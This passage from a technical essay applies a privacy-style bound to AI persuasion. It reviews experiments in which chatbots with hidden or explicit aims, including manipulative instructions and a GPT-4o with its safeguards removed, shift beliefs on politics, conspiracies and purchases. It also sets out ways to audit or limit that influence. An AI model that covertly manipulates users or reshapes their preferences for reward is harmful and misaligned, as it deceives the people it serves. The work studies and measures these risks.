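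Such properties are hard to identify, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. One popular criterion is that manipulation is hidden from its target. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this criterion includes some influence that isn't manipulative and leaves out some that is. The prosecutor hides nothing from the judge, who knows how he designed the investigation and why, yet Kamenica and Gentzkow describe such a sender as intending to manipulate the receiver's action.

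Someone who favours a quantitative approach could reply that a gain function can represent the person's own interests. For the judge, it is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and we can evaluate each source by how much it changes her true chance of being right:

| Source | Defendants convicted | Judge is right | Change from having no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% | +30 points |
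| Prosecutor's investigation | 60% | 70% | 0 |
| Trusted informant who always says "guilty" | 100% | 30% | −40 points |

This measure ranks the three sources in the order most people would expect, which no limit on leakage could do. It improves on a measure of size because it can be negative. But the prosecutor's score of zero depends on comparing the evidence with silence. Compared with full disclosure, the prosecutor leaves the judge 30 points worse off, so the measure still needs a baseline.

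The measure also depends only on results. If a doctor exaggerates the risks of smoking and the patient quits, the exaggeration scores the same as honest advice with the same effect. The score wouldn't change if we counted deception as a harm in itself, by making the source's aim part of the secret and subtracting a fixed penalty from the patient's gain whenever the source is deceptive. Alvim and colleagues showed that a penalty that doesn't depend on the person's action cancels out of the change in expected gain. The penalty would matter only in a comparison between two sources, and the result would then depend on how large the designer made it.

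The most serious difficulty is that influence can change the interests themselves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he wants never to see them, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who always wants to. Showing them lowers his satisfaction by 100 points the first time and raises it by 100 each time after that. An AI that maximises his total satisfaction, judged by what he wants at each moment, will always convert him if there are more than two steps.

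Judging by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but original preferences aren't always the right standard. In another of their examples, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his original preferences might reinforce those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence on Bob can look desirable if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. The formal model alone may therefore not be enough to determine which preferences should count. They compared eight possible standards and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was impractically cautious, often so cautious that doing nothing was the only optimal choice.

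A person's interests, if stable, could help determine the baseline. Full disclosure is the best source under every gain function for a Bayesian who can absorb everything, because every other source refines it. But real advice has to leave things out. A chatbot with room for three facts about a laptop should mention its weight to someone who travels and its price to someone short of money. Neither selection necessarily refines the other, so the best truthful baseline depends on the person asking.

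## Can experiments on AI persuasion support such a bound?

Choosing a baseline takes judgement, but once someone has chosen two aims, researchers can measure how differently people respond to them. They randomly assign people to chatbots with different instructions and compare what those people believe or do afterwards. Any difference they find rules out some values of ε.

### From an effect to ε

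Suppose 50% of people support a policy after talking to a chatbot with a neutral aim, and 60% support it after talking to one instructed to promote it. The share who support the policy is larger in the second case by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the share who don't is smaller by a factor of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The guarantee limits both factors to e^ε, so ε must be at least ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223.

Most persuasion studies ask people for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. The same method works for average ratings, because a rating divided by 100 is a payoff between 0 and 1, and the guarantee limits expected payoffs too. If a study reports only the difference δ between two groups, the limit on differences that applied to the broker can be rearranged to give

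ε ≥ ln((1 + δ)/(1 − δ)).

For a difference of 10 points this is 0.201. It is slightly less than 0.223 because the formula must hold for every starting point, including 45%, where a shift to 55% gives the lowest value.

### Persuasion compared with no persuasion

The largest experiments come from a group at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. An average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed 26.5 points.

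*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. Much of its advantage came from writing more, with 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

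In both studies, the control group differs from the others in more than the AI's aim. In the 2026 study, for instance, the control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. People who discuss a policy with an AI also learn about the policy, and honest information might also have changed their views. *DeliberationBench* (2026) addresses this by testing whether ordinary conversations with an AI change people's views in the same direction as deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. But measuring the effect of the AI's aim requires two groups who discuss the same subject with the same AI, with the AI given different instructions for each group.

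### Experiments that vary the aim

Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters towards Trump, and pro-Harris chatbots did the reverse, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the US experiment, a conversation of about six minutes moved people by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to Petrova's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (2025). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear (Nature Asia, 2025).

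The effects were much larger for conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned the AI to argue for it or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Average belief started at about 55 out of 100, rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The final averages were about 68.6 and 42.9, which are 31.4 and 57.1 points below 100, so ε ≥ ln(57.1/31.4) ≈ 0.60. Using the low end of both confidence intervals reduces this bound to 0.52.

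Neither group talked to a neutral AI. But distances between aims add up as distances between databases do, so if two aims are at least 0.60 apart, at least one of them is at least 0.30 from any neutral aim.

In the fourth experiment, three commercial models with their normal safeguards produced differences of 39 to 41 points between the two instructions, which implies an ε of at least 0.83 for each. When instructed to promote the theories, the fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused, and people who talked to it came to believe the theories less.

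*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) comes closest to the case that a bound on hidden aims is meant to cover. Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden instruction moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

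None of the studies calculates ε. The values in the last column of the next table come from applying the formulas above to the studies' published averages, and they don't account for chance variation.

| Study | What differed between the groups | Difference in points | ε must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | persuasive conversation or none | 9.4 | 0.19 |
| The same, most persuasive set-up | persuasive conversation or none | 15.9 | 0.32 |
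| Lin and colleagues, US | which candidate the AI supported | about 4 | 0.08 |
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | arguing for or against a theory | 25.7 | 0.60 |
| Kalla, hidden aim | eight weeks with or without it | 1 | 0.02 |
| Kalla, open persuasion | one persuasive conversation or none | 21 | 0.43 |

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no evidence that the large effects in studies have carried over to the real world. These findings are reassuring about politics, but a hidden aim can influence users only when its subject comes up, and shopping or health might come up much more often than an economic policy.

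### A developer's evaluation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model had a covert goal, such as getting people to put more of a hypothetical sum into a risky fund. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking to a model explicitly told to use manipulative tactics, compared with 35% of those in the control group, who read a set of cards.

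Those percentages would give an ε of 0.62, but that ε would not measure the influence of the aim. The cards favoured the same choice as the model, so the comparison is between two ways of pursuing the same aim.

The study's other group provides a better comparison. Its model had the same goal but was not instructed to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. In the health experiments, which concerned invented food supplements, 40.7% of people who began with the opposite preference switched after talking to this model, and 55.1% switched after talking to the model explicitly instructed to manipulate, so ε is at least ln(55.1/40.7) ≈ 0.30. The differences for public policy and finance were not statistically significant.

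The evaluation also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the conversations about public policy. They appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies with the explicit instruction and 8.8% without it. But more frequent use of these tactics did not consistently change more minds, so a developer who measured only the tactics or only their effect could misjudge the other.

### Why the figures are only lower bounds

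The effect measured in a persuasion experiment gives only a lower limit on ε, as with attacks on trained models, and the true value can be far higher.

Kalla's 1-point average effect could mean that everyone became slightly more likely to change their answer, or that one person in a hundred did whatever the chatbot wanted and nobody else was affected. The average alone cannot distinguish these cases, because each participant experiences only one of the conditions. Costello and colleagues used a machine-learning method to estimate who was easiest to influence. The two instructions produced beliefs 17.5 points apart in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points apart in the most movable quarter. The corresponding lower bounds on ε are 0.35 and 0.83, and even the second comes from an average over hundreds of people.

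Average ratings also hide large changes. When the AI argued against a theory in the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position. If 1% of the other group became that much more sceptical, the ratio between the two percentages would be 16, and ε would be at least 2.8 instead of 0.60.

Results from one population may not carry over to another. In DeepMind's study, 22 of 24 statistical comparisons between India and the other two countries showed a significant difference in how people responded.

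An operator can also look for more persuasive messages than those a study tested. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, enough to match or exceed a much larger commercial model. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. A limit based on the effect measured before either change would soon have been too low.

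Most studies measure opinions, and actions can respond differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) gave participants the chance to sign real petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that such work has found that effects on attitudes and actions can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information, which work best on attitudes, do less to produce political action. In one test in their own study, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, which implies an ε of at least 0.43. Costello and colleagues found that arguing for a conspiracy theory changed beliefs about as much as arguing against it, but had far less effect on what people were willing to post about it.

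The effects of persuasion also fade with time. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that 57% of a chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks. In the 2026 study, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months. The composition rules don't account for forgetting, so the bound they give is probably far too high for someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a year. Nobody has shown how much too high, because almost all of these experiments involve one short conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

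### Looking at the text instead

A person's opinion results from processing the AI's messages, so it can reveal only part of the difference between two aims, and the messages reveal more. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, an automated classifier judged that the AI argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations when told to do so. When told to argue against the theory, it did so in 99% of conversations, so it argued for the theory in at most about 1%. The ratio of these rates is at least about 97, which gives ε ≥ 4.6, whereas the effect on beliefs in the same experiment gives only ε ≥ 0.51.

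A safeguard can also affect the two measures differently. In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, which cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds. It still argued for the theory in 85% of conversations under one instruction and in at most about 0.5% under the other, a ratio of 170 and an ε of at least 5.1. The small percentages represent a handful of conversations, so the apparent increase from 4.6 may be chance. Similarly, a refusal that works four times out of five prevents most of the harm but does little to reduce the ratio. Even GPT-5.2, which attempted to promote the theory in 21% of conversations, would have an ε of at least 3.0 if it did so in 1% of conversations under the opposite instruction.

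Someone with access to the model can go further than classifying replies. A language model writes one *token* at a time, a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An auditor can therefore take a reply y that the model wrote under aim a, run the model on the same text under aim a′, and calculate

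L(y) = the sum, over all tokens t in the reply, of ln( p(t | earlier text, a) / p(t | earlier text, a′) ).

For that one reply, this is the exact logarithm of the ratio that ε limits. For a whole conversation, the auditor adds the values for all the AI's replies.

To find ε, the auditor would need the largest value of |L(y)| over all possible replies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 400 tokens, so nobody can check them all. ε may also be infinite, because many systems never choose tokens below a probability threshold, and a token that falls below it under one aim but not the other makes the ratio infinite.

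Total variation, the T of Bayes security, is much easier to estimate. For two aims and a given question, it is the average of

the larger of 0 and 1 − e^(−L(y))

over replies y that the model writes under aim a. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so with 1,000 sampled replies the estimate is usually within about 3 percentage points. Post-processing cannot increase T, so it limits the effect on every reader. If T were 4% for some question, no reader's chance of buying a product could differ by more than 4 percentage points between the two aims.

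The estimate covers only the questions, aims and version of the model that the auditor tests. It can also be far higher than the real effect. For GPT-4o arguing for and against conspiracy theories, T is at least 96%, while beliefs differed by 25 points. Harmless differences also raise T. If a sponsored chatbot always began with "Certainly" and an unsponsored one with "Sure", T would be 100% even if they gave identical advice. The method is therefore most useful where an aim is supposed to make no difference, as in OpenAI's statement that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. A T close to zero would be strong evidence for such a claim, and if T were high, the auditor would know which replies to read.

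### Building the limit into the model

A designer could enforce a limit on ε instead of measuring it. The model gives each possible token a score s and chooses it with probability proportional to e^s, much as the exponential mechanism does. The system could run the model twice, with and without the aim, and adjust the scores from the first run so that each is within Δ of its counterpart in the second. Each e^s then differs from its counterpart by a factor of at most e^Δ, and so does their total, so each token's probability differs by a factor of at most e^(2Δ). This guarantees an ε of 2Δ for every token, whatever came before it.

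The guarantee weakens with every token. In the 2026 study, a typical conversation contained six AI replies of 294 words each, or about 2,350 tokens in total. If the designer adds up the values of ε, a total of 0.1 allows only about 0.00004 per token. The exact calculation allows more, about 0.0025 per token, to keep a choice with a 50% probability below 54.8%. Even then, a token with a 50% probability under the neutral aim could have a probability of at most about 50.1% under any other aim.

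Pulling the scores towards those of the neutral run keeps the text fluent, but getting the same guarantee by adding randomness would not. Dividing all the scores by a number called the *temperature* makes the choice of token more random and reduces the effect of any change in the scores. If the aim changed some scores by 5, guaranteeing 0.0025 per token this way would take a temperature of 4,000, at which every token in the vocabulary is almost equally likely and the output is gibberish.

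Another method applies the limit to a whole reply, so the length doesn't matter. Let p₁(y) and p₀(y) be the probabilities of reply y with and without the aim, and let c = 1 − e^(−ε). The system drafts a reply with the aim and sends it with probability c·p₀(y)/p₁(y), or with certainty if that exceeds 1. Otherwise, it discards the draft and sends a new reply written without the aim. If A is the overall chance of sending the draft, the probability of sending y is

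(the smaller of p₁(y) and c·p₀(y)) + (1 − A)·p₀(y).

A is at most c, so this is at least (1 − c)·p₀(y) = e^(−ε)·p₀(y). It is also at most (1 + c)·p₀(y), which never exceeds e^ε·p₀(y). Each reply's probability is therefore within a factor of e^ε of its probability under the neutral aim. At ε = 0.1, six such replies could raise a 50% choice to at most about 60%.

At that setting, the system sends the draft less than 10% of the time, and a typical sales pitch would hardly ever get through. If the aim made each token of a 400-token reply more probable by an average factor of e^0.1, the whole reply would be e⁴⁰ times as probable with the aim as without it, and the system would almost certainly discard it. This doesn't disadvantage the shopper, because both runs use the same question and facts. But the operator loses almost all of the aim's intended effects, including harmless ones such as a friendlier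 tone, unless the neutral run also includes the instructions for those. Keeping the aim from the model would take less computation and give ε = 0.

The filter is more useful when the aim comes from training, because the neutral run could then use a different model, such as an earlier version from before the company trained it to sell. But the filter restricts better answers as well as biased ones. If the newer model has learned to recognise a rare disease that the older one names only 1% of the time, at ε = 0.1 the filtered system can name it at most 1.1% of the time.
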